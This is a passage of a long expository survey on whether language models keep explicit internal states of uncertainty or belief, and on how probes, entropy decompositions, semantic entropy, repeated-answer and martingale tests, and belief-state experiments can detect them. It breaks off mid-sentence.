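# Whether language models maintain an explicit epistemic state, and how to test for it

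## What would count as an explicit epistemic state

A large language model is trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, then trained further to answer questions as an assistant would. Suppose someone asks such a model what a bushel of oats cost at a provincial market in March 1871, and it replies "I'm not certain". Perhaps the model has an internal state indicating that it lacks the figure, and the reply reports that state. Or perhaps the reply is just a likely continuation of the conversation, because people who write about obscure prices tend to hedge and the training text contains thousands of their hedges.

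A model's reply reads the same whether or not it reflects an explicit epistemic state, and a good track record would not show which is the case. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes measuring a model's confidence from eliciting numbers that happen to be calibrated. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. The paper repeats a warning from the machine-learning literature that a model could reach calibration by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have degrees of confidence at all. Researchers usually measure confidence by asking the model for a number, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or reading off the probability of the word "True". Any of these methods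 might give wrong results even if the confidence exists.

An epistemic state is an internal condition of a model that records which claims the model treats as true, how strongly, and which it leaves open. The state is explicit if researchers can locate it in the model's computation. A tendency to hedge in the right places would not qualify if it were spread across billions of parameters.

### From text to probabilities

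Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at that position. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

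Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the probability of token i. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and a 90/10 split gives about 0.47.

A model's hidden states contain more information than its next-token distribution. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the final hidden state determines the distribution but cannot be recovered from it, because the last steps discard information such as the length of the vector. Their example is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open-weight model. Its sampled answers to a mathematics question were wrong but agreed with one another, so the answers alone suggested confidence. The hidden state, however, lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

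Researchers often use two tools to read hidden states. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from the hidden state alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a very large learned set. Each direction is called a latent, and many have a recognisable meaning. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which about a hundred were active at a time and just under half seemed interpretable. An autoencoder changes the basis in which people read the hidden state without adding information to it.

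### Missing knowledge, irreducible variation and ambiguity

The price of oats in March 1871 was a definite figure, which some ledger may record. A model that cannot give it lacks knowledge. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would remove it. By contrast, someone who knows everything relevant about a fair coin can still only give the next toss a one-half probability of landing heads. Statisticians call this irreducible variation, or aleatoric uncertainty.

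A question is ambiguous when its wording has two or more readings with different right answers. For example, "Who won the deciding match?" doesn't specify a competition or a year. A model might have stored the winner of every final ever played and still be unable to answer, because it lacks the information about which match the asker meant. Surveys of uncertainty in language models often classify such cases as underspecification.

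The boundaries between these kinds of uncertainty depend on the available information. Liang and colleagues give the example of two classes of object that overlap on the only feature measured. The uncertainty about which class an object belongs to looks irreducible, but measuring a second feature that separates the classes shows that it came from missing knowledge. Similarly, the ambiguous question about the match becomes an ordinary question of fact once the asker names the tournament.

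Entropy can be the same whether a model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, chance or ambiguity. If the model assigns probability one half to each of two answers, the entropy is 1 bit whether the answers are two candidate prices, heads and tails, or the champions of two matches that the question could refer to. But the sensible response differs in each case. The model should look up the price, give the odds for the coin, and ask which match the user means. A Bayesian formula splits entropy into a missing-knowledge part and an irreducible part, but it requires a distribution over the model's parameters and has no term for ambiguity.

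### Five requirements

An epistemic state is more explicit the more fully it meets five requirements. The later requirements are generally harder to meet and to test.

The first condition is that researchers can read the epistemic state from the model's hidden state. This is a weak condition on its own, because the final hidden state fixes the next-token distribution, so anything computable from that distribution, including its entropy, can in principle be recovered from the hidden state. Probes also pick up features that merely correlate with the property they are meant to find. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall their own test of probes that separated true statements from false ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy but turned out not to detect truth. The training sentences had contained no negations. When the researchers added sentences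 such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had received some training on other negated sentences.

A state should also come in degrees or as a mixture. A binary signal that turns on for hard questions would leave out most of what "how strongly" means. In the oats example, we would hope to find weight spread over a range of prices. In the match example, we would hope to find several readings held at once, each with its own weight, rather than a weak commitment to one of them.

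Third, the state should differ according to the kind of uncertainty. A general signal that rises for the oats, the coin and the match alike might still help the model decide when to slow down, but the model could not use it to choose between searching, stating odds and asking a question.

The fourth requirement is that the state persists across the text and changes when evidence arrives. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) fed Llama-3.2-1B, another small open-weight model, long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the curve's mean and spread, and its hidden states lay along smooth, curved surfaces where position corresponded to those two quantities. After a thousand numbers, the researchers switched the mean from 300 to 700. The predicted mean shifted quickly, while the predicted spread widened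 and then took about 300 tokens to settle back, roughly as one would expect of a system that had become unsure which curve the numbers came from. Moving the hidden states along the surface shifted the predicted mean while largely preserving the shape of the curve, whereas moving them in a straight line made the predictions too broad. In this task, the curve the model infers is almost the same as the distribution it predicts, so the experiment is better evidence that the model updates a state than that the state is separate from its output.

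The training objective does not, in general, guarantee that such a state will form. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some kinds of sequence, a model can succeed at next-token prediction even though the vector feeding its output stage is not a belief state, meaning a compact summary of the past that suffices for predicting everything that follows. The theorem does not rule out that a particular model has formed a belief state, so that has to be tested by experiment.

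The final requirement is that the model's own computation must use the state. Herrmann and Levinstein give a hypothetical example in which a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers locate the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards falsity, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead. That would be evidence that the model had been relying on what the researchers altered. Real cases are harder to interpret because a signal can accompany a behaviour, control it under intervention or be sufficient to produce it without being what the model ordinarily uses.

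### Philosophical criteria for belief

These requirements overlap with criteria philosophers have proposed for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein name four, each a matter of degree. Accuracy means that what the probe decodes is mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Coherence means that it respects logic or the probability axioms and stays consistent under rephrasing. For example, a model that gives high confidence to "the cup is to the right of the dog" should give the same confidence to "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity means that the model uses the same code across subjects, so that a probe fitted on cities also works on chemistry. The fourth criterion, use, is the same as the fifth requirement above.

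Other aspects of an epistemic state fit Herrmann and Levinstein's scheme for belief less well. A model can be appropriately uncertain about a claim without leaning towards the truth, so its uncertainty has to be judged largely by calibration rather than accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest this in passing with the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, to which a reasonable model should assign a probability of one half. They leave updating open because they considered methods for tracking beliefs over time too immature. Ambiguity falls outside their scheme almost by definition, since they say that training and testing a belief probe requires "well-settled, unambiguous, factual claims". An answer to "Who won the deciding match?", for example, has no truth value to decode until someone chooses an interpretation of the question.

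The five requirements do not include uniformity, which would mean representing uncertainty the same way across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity pragmatic, because a code that varied by subject would be of little help to an interpreter. They cite weak evidence that models lack it, since earlier work found different truth directions even for affirmative and negative statements about cities. A model could in principle store doubt about football in one direction and doubt about chemistry in another and still use both. It would then have explicit states, but an engineer would have no single measure of uncertainty to monitor.

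Chalmers starts from propositional attitudes, which pair an attitude such as believing or wanting with a proposition such as "it will rain today". The most relevant attitude here is credence, or degree of belief. Chalmers imagines a "thought log" of a chess program, with entries such as a judgement, held with credence 0.8, that a certain move will win. Such an entry needs both a degree and a proposition it applies to. A latent that merely fires when the model is unsure supplies the degree but not the proposition. Chalmers allows that a latent might encode the model's own uncertainty, but warns in a similar case that a "sycophancy" latent may mark flattering behaviour without the concept of flattery being active. Conversely, a latent that fires on passages about doubt may encode the topic of doubt when the model itself is not in doubt.

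Chalmers notes that theories of mental content usually appeal to information (what a state correlates with upstream) or to use (what it brings about downstream), and that many now appeal to both. Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use. Chalmers also suggests that we can study these states without deciding whether a model has a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature and has a target, in a thin sense that nobody disputes, and "generalized" attitudes of this kind are enough for prediction and explanation. The five requirements are meant in that thin sense.

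### The deflationary view

Some writers hold that language models have no explicit epistemic state. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk over tokens. At each step, the model draws from a distribution that training has fitted to human writing. Settings such as temperature widen or narrow that distribution, but none adds a constraint tied to truth. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, and they find "no internal symmetry break" between them. A larger model estimates the distribution more finely but still has no such constraint. They therefore regard statements such as "I'm not sure" as "linguistic constructions, not internal confidence signals". They add that a model must always produce something, so it cannot suspend judgement as a person can.

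The view is stronger because it can explain why the hedges so often look apt. People's hedges cluster around things like obscure prices and disputed dates, so a system that has learned where people hedge will hedge in roughly the right places. Pretraining also rewards a good guess about whether the writer of a passage was sure, even if the model doesn't have the answer. An internal gauge of the model's own ignorance then seems unnecessary. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this the superfluity argument and sets it out in order to answer it. As a fallback, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) concedes for argument's sake that models might have implicit beliefs, but holds that these would concern statistical correlations between tokens. On that reading, a probe might find an internal gauge that works well but tracks only the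 model's uncertainty about text.

Murray Shanahan is often grouped with those who deny that language models have beliefs, because he once remarked that a bare language model does not really know anything. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He says his point was about when the word "belief" is apt. A plain chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full by going to look, and the word becomes more apt as developers give a model images, tools and a body with which to check such things.

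Parts of the deflationary case are weaker than they look. A model must always emit a token, but it need not always give an answer, since it can emit "I don't know". The argument from training infers how a system works inside from what it was optimised for. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that natural selection optimised people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some domains as a means to it. Grzankowski and colleagues make the more general point that next-token prediction makes belief superfluous only if the two explanations compete and the first is better. It is not obvious that they compete, since neurons and reasons can both explain why someone took an umbrella. And "it predicted the next token" fits a hedge and a confident error equally well, so it can't be used to forecast either. As for the missing symmetry break, the sampling step does treat true and false continuations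 alike, but whether the layers that produce the probabilities also do so is an empirical question.

Recent behavioural evidence is harder for the deflationist to dismiss, at least for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models sixteen prompts about each case in three sets of 500. The sets covered patients who might have kidney disease, games of the bluffing game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weak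 models did much worse. In the best models, one explicitly stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from behaviour alone, but that doubt seems out of date for the strongest models of 2026.

Still, the number comes from Smolin and Wilder's statistical analysis, and they did not examine any hidden states. They grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that it amounts to belief. They also found that part of the state can be in the text a model writes rather than inside the network. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned in writing about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning they had just written.

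### Where the two accounts part

In the oats example, two models might differ only in that one has learned the market's ledgers. If models hedge by imitating human hedgers, both should hedge, because the question sounds equally obscure in both cases. If hedging reports a state, only the model that hasn't learned the ledgers should hedge. A deflationist may answer that learning the ledgers made the right figure a likely continuation, and so made the hedge less likely. But a reply usually starts with "I'm not certain" or "The price was" before any figure appears. For that early choice to depend on the model's own gaps rather than on how obscure the question sounds, something in the model at that position must already carry information about whether the figure is available.

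Interventions should also distinguish the accounts. Suppose researchers increase a candidate signal without changing the prompt. If the signal is an epistemic state that the model uses, several behaviours should change together: how much the model hedges, what odds it accepts in a bet, and how readily it looks something up. If the signal affects only the vocabulary of doubt, the model will write more hedging words but bet as before. The fallback position, that any internal gauge is about tokens, leads to no separate prediction here. That disagreement is over what the state is about, so both sides could agree on every measurement.

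Ambiguity can be tested by keeping a question the same and changing the text before it. Suppose a model reads "Who won the deciding match?" after a page that mentions one tournament, and again after a page that mentions two. On the state account, the hidden states in the second case should represent both readings, with some weight on each, and adding a sentence that names the tournament should shift that weight, even if the model never mentions the ambiguity. The deflationary account gives reason to expect only that the model will remark on ambiguity where people usually do, not that it will represent both readings.

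## What output probabilities can and cannot show

A model's next-token distribution is the easiest evidence to collect about its uncertainty, because the model computes one at every step. According to a common argument, this distribution cannot show whether the model lacks an answer or the question has several good ones.

### The output-layer argument

A transformer's output probabilities must sum to 1, and there is no separate number for "no basis for an answer". That is why the oats and the coin could produce the same even split.

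*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that gives a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The model may have learned that this coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases, so that 50 per cent is an average that is wrong for both. The prediction is calibrated either way, since heads comes up half the time. The probability of an answer also depends on its wording. If someone asks about digit 5641 of π, a model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because it could just as well have replied "Sure, it's an odd number".

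For many purposes the difference doesn't matter. The blog post *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty by giving predictions* (2024) notes that a forecaster scored only on outcomes needs only one good probability, although someone who wants a summary of the current state of knowledge may feel that something is missing. For the same reason, AI systems' strong results in 2026 forecasting contests show that their output probabilities are useful, but not how the systems represent them internally.

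The argument is correct about a single set of probabilities over answers. But a model also has hidden states, it writes more than one token, and people can question it more than once.

### Replies to the argument

Two hidden states can differ even if the distributions they produce have the same entropy. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for such differences in ordinary text. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, whereas "Vänern is" has many. To label thousands of such cases, they used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They selected tokens from new Wikipedia articles for which the predictions of LLaMA 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. They counted the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge if LLaMA 30B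 was almost certain at the same place, and as irreducible variation if LLaMA 30B was about equally unsure.

A linear probe on the small model's hidden states distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The small model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.54. The probe also worked fairly well on kinds of text it was not trained on, with 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings.

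The comparison probably overstates the advantage of hidden states. Entropy is a single number that doesn't show which tokens are competing, whether four dates or "a", "the" and "located". A probe that read the full distribution would have had that information and might have closed part of the gap. The 0.94 also comes from a version of the task without borderline tokens. Including them lowered accuracy for one pair of models from about 85 to about 75 per cent. The larger model also lacks some knowledge, so some of the "irreducible" labels must be wrong.

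A model can also state the kind of uncertainty in words. Nothing in the output layer prevents it from writing "the coin is fair" in one case and "I don't have that figure" in another. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained to write a special marker in its reasoning whenever it is unsure. The trained model still made some errors without writing the marker. Asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, it answered golf in a single step, with no marker, when the answer was water polo. The paper notes that such a short reply contained no reasoning in which doubt could appear. In another example, the model before this training was asked who released the 2012 record "Red". It answered Taylor Swift, but the answer key had the record company. The paper counts this as missing knowledge, but "released" can refer to either the artist or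 the company, so the model may have interpreted the question differently.

Words of this kind show that a model can express the distinction but, as in the oats example, they could either reflect an epistemic state or imitate the way people hedge.

Comparing several outputs can reveal differences in epistemic state that a single output cannot. For example, the first prediction should be the same for a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias, but after a toss is observed, only the prediction for the coin of unknown bias should change. Most of the methods below rely on this kind of comparison.

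### Splitting entropy into two parts

The standard formula imagines many versions of a model, each with different parameters that fit the training data reasonably well:

H[y | x] = E[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I[y ; θ | x]

Here x is the question, y the answer and θ the parameters. The term on the left is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over all the versions. The expected entropy, E[ H[y | x, θ] ], is how uncertain the versions' predictions are on average. The mutual information, I[y ; θ | x], is the first quantity minus the second, and it measures how much the versions' predictions differ.

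Suppose there are only two versions of the model. One is certain that the oats cost three shillings, and the other is certain that they cost four. Averaging their predictions gives an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version is certain, so the expected entropy is 0 and the whole bit is mutual information. If both versions instead give a fair coin a one-half probability of heads, the total entropy is again 1 bit, but all of it is expected entropy. More training data on oats would remove the disagreement about their price, so statisticians interpret mutual information as missing knowledge.

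But a developer normally has only one version of a large model. Training several from scratch would multiply an enormous cost, and the distribution over billions of parameters is hard to approximate well. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) state in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that the mutual information has no tractable estimator for models of this size. Even an affordable ensemble could mislead. In a small demonstration by Johnson and colleagues, the members of an ensemble were all too simple to fit part of a curve, so they agreed on wrong values there.

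Grünefeld and colleagues used variance as a substitute measure of missing knowledge. They estimated how much the probability of an answer would change if the parameters shifted slightly, by taking the gradient of that probability with respect to every parameter and squaring its length. They tracked this number and two measures of irreducible variation while five models with up to 8 billion parameters worked through problems step by step. The shape of the resulting curves predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on school mathematics, or 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. On logic puzzles, however, the model with the best mathematics score did little better than chance. The measure of missing knowledge alone predicted errors slightly less well than the measures of irreducible variation, so the experiment gives little reason to think that separating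 the two kinds of uncertainty helped.

Another way around the problem is to vary the question instead of the parameters. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method by Hou and colleagues in which a model answers several clarified versions of a question. The mutual information between the answer and the clarification then measures how much the answers differ between interpretations. It would be high for "Who won the deciding match?" if each clarification named a tournament with a different champion. Hou and colleagues class this as aleatoric uncertainty, whereas in the original formula, mutual information was the epistemic part. Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on whatever the researchers vary, and they have to decide what kind of uncertainty that represents.

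### Semantic entropy

Entropy over tokens also counts mere differences in wording. "Three shillings", "3s." and "It cost three shillings a bushel" all give the same price. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to remove this effect.

The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), for example, takes ten. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. Finally, the method adds up the probability in each group and computes

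SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of group c. Suppose that six of ten replies about the oats mean three shillings, three mean four shillings and one means five. The semantic entropy is about 1.30 bits. If all ten replies had different wordings, the entropy over wordings would have been 3.32 bits.

The idea carries over to computer programs, where "same meaning" has an exact definition. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, grouped programs by whether they behaved identically, as far as a time-limited automatic check could tell. On easy problems, the semantic entropy of GPT-3.5's programs correlated at −0.56 with the share of tests that its top program passed, while the probability the model assigned to that program correlated at only 0.17. Calculating the entropy with every sampled program treated as equally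 likely worked almost as well, at −0.51, so most of the useful information for these long outputs was in how often the samples agreed.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. If the model answers "three shillings" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is 0 even if the correct price was four. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets, the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all its samples had the same meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes that semantic entropy detects uncertainty rather than incorrectness. It tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, but the values overlapped so much that the AUROC was 0.58. Probes on hidden states reached AUROCs between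 0.77 and 0.92.

A score of 0 on a repeated error may correctly reflect the model's epistemic state. A model that learned a misconception from its training text could hold it firmly, as a person might who has never heard it questioned. The better probe scores show that such errors often differ internally from correct answers, but a probe trained on correctness may be detecting something other than doubt.

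Semantic entropy can also be high because a model gives several different valid answers, so *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) objects that it does not separate diversity from uncertainty. A request to name a French river would get a high score, and so would an ambiguous question if the samples followed different readings. Researchers also disagree about what kind of uncertainty the score measures. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* discusses it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, whereas *Semantic Energy* says it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Since semantic entropy is the entropy of a single distribution, the output-layer argument applies to it in full.

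### Showing the model its own answer

Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024) that does separate the two kinds, at least in principle. As Sharma and David describe the procedure, the researchers sample answers to a question, add each answer to the prompt, and ask the question again. They group the answers by meaning and then compute the mutual information between the first answer and the second:

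I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where p(a, b) is the probability of getting answer a and then answer b, and p(a) and p(b) are the overall probabilities of each. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), every logarithm is 0, and so is the sum.

For a question with two equally likely answers, A and B, the table compares a model that ignores its first answer with one that repeats it 90 per cent of the time.

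| First answer, then second | Ignores the first answer | Repeats it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B, then A | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B, then B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | about 0.53 bits |

In the right-hand column, the two repeating pairs contribute 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.76 bits. The two switching pairs contribute 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −0.23 bits. Entropy over single answers would be 1 bit for both models.

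Repeating an answer in the prompt can indicate missing knowledge because a model that doesn't know the answer should treat the repeated one as evidence. Suppose the model is split between three and four shillings as the price of the oats. The oats had one definite price, so a prompt that already contains "three shillings" gives the model some reason to favour that answer. With a fair coin, a previous "heads" gives it no reason to expect heads again. The answer in the prompt is the model's own guess and adds no information about the price, so the test relies on the model treating the text as though a better-informed person had written it.

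Johnson and colleagues turn the same idea into a training method. They compare the model to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper, which only helps if the student doesn't already know the answer. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to each question and let it see one while predicting the other. If the model is calibrated on pairs, then

V(y) = p(y) × [ p(y after seeing y) − p(y) ]

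gives the variance of the true probability of y among the cases that the model cannot tell apart. For a coin known to be fair, a toss changes nothing and V is 0. For a coin that lands heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, with both equally likely, the chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.82 after one head. V is then 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which is the square of 0.4, exactly the distance between 0.5 and either of the possible values. The proof depends on calibration over pairs, however, and developers do not normally train language models on pairs of independent answers to the same question.

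Ahdritz and colleagues first trained a small transformer on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and some with answers that changed at random. When a prompt included an answer, the model copied it for the fixed questions and ignored it for the random ones, as the theory predicts. Results were mixed when they tried a version of the test on existing models, using the larger-model labels described above. For LLaMA 7B, the test separated missing knowledge from irreducible variation with an AUROC of about 0.7, compared with about 0.55 for entropy. For Pythia, another family of open-weight models, the test performed close to chance. The LLaMA result also dropped from 0.68 to 0.56 when the prompt had no marker for the start of a new document. How readily a model copies text evidently depends on formatting as well as on the model's knowledge.

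On programs, the repeated-answer test did worse than semantic entropy, with a correlation of −0.22 against −0.56 on the easy problems for GPT-3.5. Sharma and David suspect that this is because programming problems are seldom ambiguous, so there was little irreducible variation to remove. Like semantic entropy, the test also cannot detect consistent errors, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a mutual information of 0. Mutual information also counts any dependence between answers, so a model that treated the repeated question as a request for something different, and switched every time, would score a full bit even though the switching doesn't show a lack of knowledge.

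### Coherent updating and the martingale test

In the example with 90 per cent repetition, the model gives A a probability of 0.9 after seeing A and 0.1 after seeing B. Each answer changes the prediction a lot, but the average is still 0.5. Coherent updating requires this average to equal the probability the model gave A before seeing either answer. If the model gave A a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B, the average would be 0.6, which would be a shift towards A without any evidence for it.

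Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, write it as

p(next item | data so far) = p(item k steps ahead | data so far)

where the model itself generates the items in between. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The patients' order carries no information, so the prediction for a given patient shouldn't depend on whether the model fills in that patient first or last. Falck and colleagues call a violation an "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its prediction by querying itself.

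The property also lets researchers measure missing knowledge without a distribution over parameters. A model could continue a list of coin tosses for a very long time, repeatedly and from the same starting point. If it treats the coin as fair, every continuation ends up about half heads. If it treats the bias as unknown, some continuations settle near 90 per cent heads and others near 10. Falck and colleagues show that the spread of these end points is the missing knowledge, and that a single next-step distribution cannot reveal it. The repeated-answer test is a very short version of this experiment. If the model is coherent and its answers are independent once the parameters are fixed, the test's mutual information can't exceed the parameter term in the entropy formula. The test therefore gives a lower limit on that term, which researchers cannot compute directly.

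Falck and colleagues ran the test on six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, and compared each with a standard Bayesian calculation. When the prompt contained 50 coin tosses and the models generated 25 more, most stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Violations became more common when the models generated 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a list of patients' symptoms and diagnoses written in words. The researchers also checked whether the spread of end points shrank at the proper rate as the prompt grew. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained only a few tosses.

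These models are old, and the tasks are far from ordinary use. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to multiple-choice questions, where they could read the exact probability of each option. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one long list. On a common-sense question, its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently sampled answers at the start of the list removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones also reduced the drift.

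Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it cannot reach immediately, but their accuracy figures make this hard to accept for the plain version of the procedure. On the common-sense questions, the long lists gave the right option 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the researchers just asked the question. The levelling-off may reflect the model settling into a pattern of letters more than reaching its real opinion. With five sampled answers at the start, accuracy returned to 78 per cent. Kim and colleagues also found that less drift did not always mean better calibration, and they stress that a coherent model can still be badly calibrated.

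Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that a predictor can have the martingale property and still give different predictions when the same observations arrive in a different order, which no Bayesian would do if order carries no information. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that reordering examples changes a transformer's predictions and that this rules out exact Bayesian updating, but it argues for measuring the size of the discrepancy instead of treating the test as pass or fail. That approach seems better for testing for an epistemic state too, since people update imperfectly and still have beliefs.

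*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related measure to written reasoning, comparing a model's stated belief before reasoning with the change in that belief afterwards. If the reasoning responds only to evidence, the initial belief should not predict the change. The paper uses the term "belief entrenchment" for cases where models that start out favourable to a claim reliably become more so.

### How much each observation point reveals

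The methods described so far read a model at different places, which Liang and colleagues arrange in the order the model computes them. The first is the set of separate updates to the residual stream, followed by the hidden state, the next-token distribution and the distribution over the meanings of sampled answers. Each place determines the next, and each step discards information. For example, adding up the updates hides which component contributed what, and grouping answers by meaning hides their wording.

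Liang and colleagues tested how much the discarded information matters by training probes to predict whether an answer was correct. They began with features from the distribution over meanings, using 20 sampled answers, and then added features from each inner point in turn. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of open trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA) and one multiple-choice exam (MMLU).

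| Features available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| + next-token distributions | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| + separate component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The sampled answers already contained most of the information about correctness that these probes could extract. Using the hidden states added even less for the base version of the same model and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It added almost nothing on the multiple-choice exam, because a single-letter answer has no wording to discard. The hidden states helped most on confident errors, which semantic entropy tends to miss.

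These small gains are compatible with the large advantage for hidden states that Ahdritz and colleagues found, because the experiments tested different things. Samples often disagree when an answer is wrong, so the outputs already contain much of the evidence about correctness. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to predict the kind of uncertainty among tokens with similar entropy, so entropy could help only a little. Success at predicting errors is therefore weak evidence about whether a model distinguishes a gap in its knowledge from a question with several good answers.

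## Experiments in which the correct belief is known

It is impossible to calculate exactly how confident a model should be about the price of oats in March 1871, because nobody can list everything in its training text that bears on the question. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing the process that generates the training data. They give the process hidden states, generate long sequences of symbols from it, and train a small transformer to predict the next symbol. Because they know the rules of the process, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability an ideal observer should assign to each hidden state after every symbol. They then look for the same probabilities inside the network.

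The process that generates the data is usually a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among a few unobserved states and emits a symbol at each step. These process states are separate from the transformer's hidden states. A belief state is a probability distribution over the process states, given the symbols so far.

### A two-state example

Suppose a switch in another room controls a lamp. Each flash of the lamp is red with probability 0.8 when the switch is up and 0.2 when it is down, and is otherwise green. Between flashes, the switch changes position with probability 0.1. An observer who sees only the flashes starts with a probability of 0.5 that the switch is up.

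The first flash is red, so the probability that the switch is up becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Before the second flash, the switch may have moved, which makes the observer less sure:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The second flash is also red:

(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

If the second flash had been green, the result would have been about 0.42. It would not have returned to exactly 0.5, because the newer flash is better evidence of where the switch is now.

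In this example, each belief about the switch leads to a different prediction for the next flash, so anyone who knows the observer's prediction can work out the belief. Finding the belief inside a network trained on the lamp would therefore tell us little that we couldn't work out from its output probabilities.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, carried out this kind of experiment with two processes. They write the update for any number of process states as

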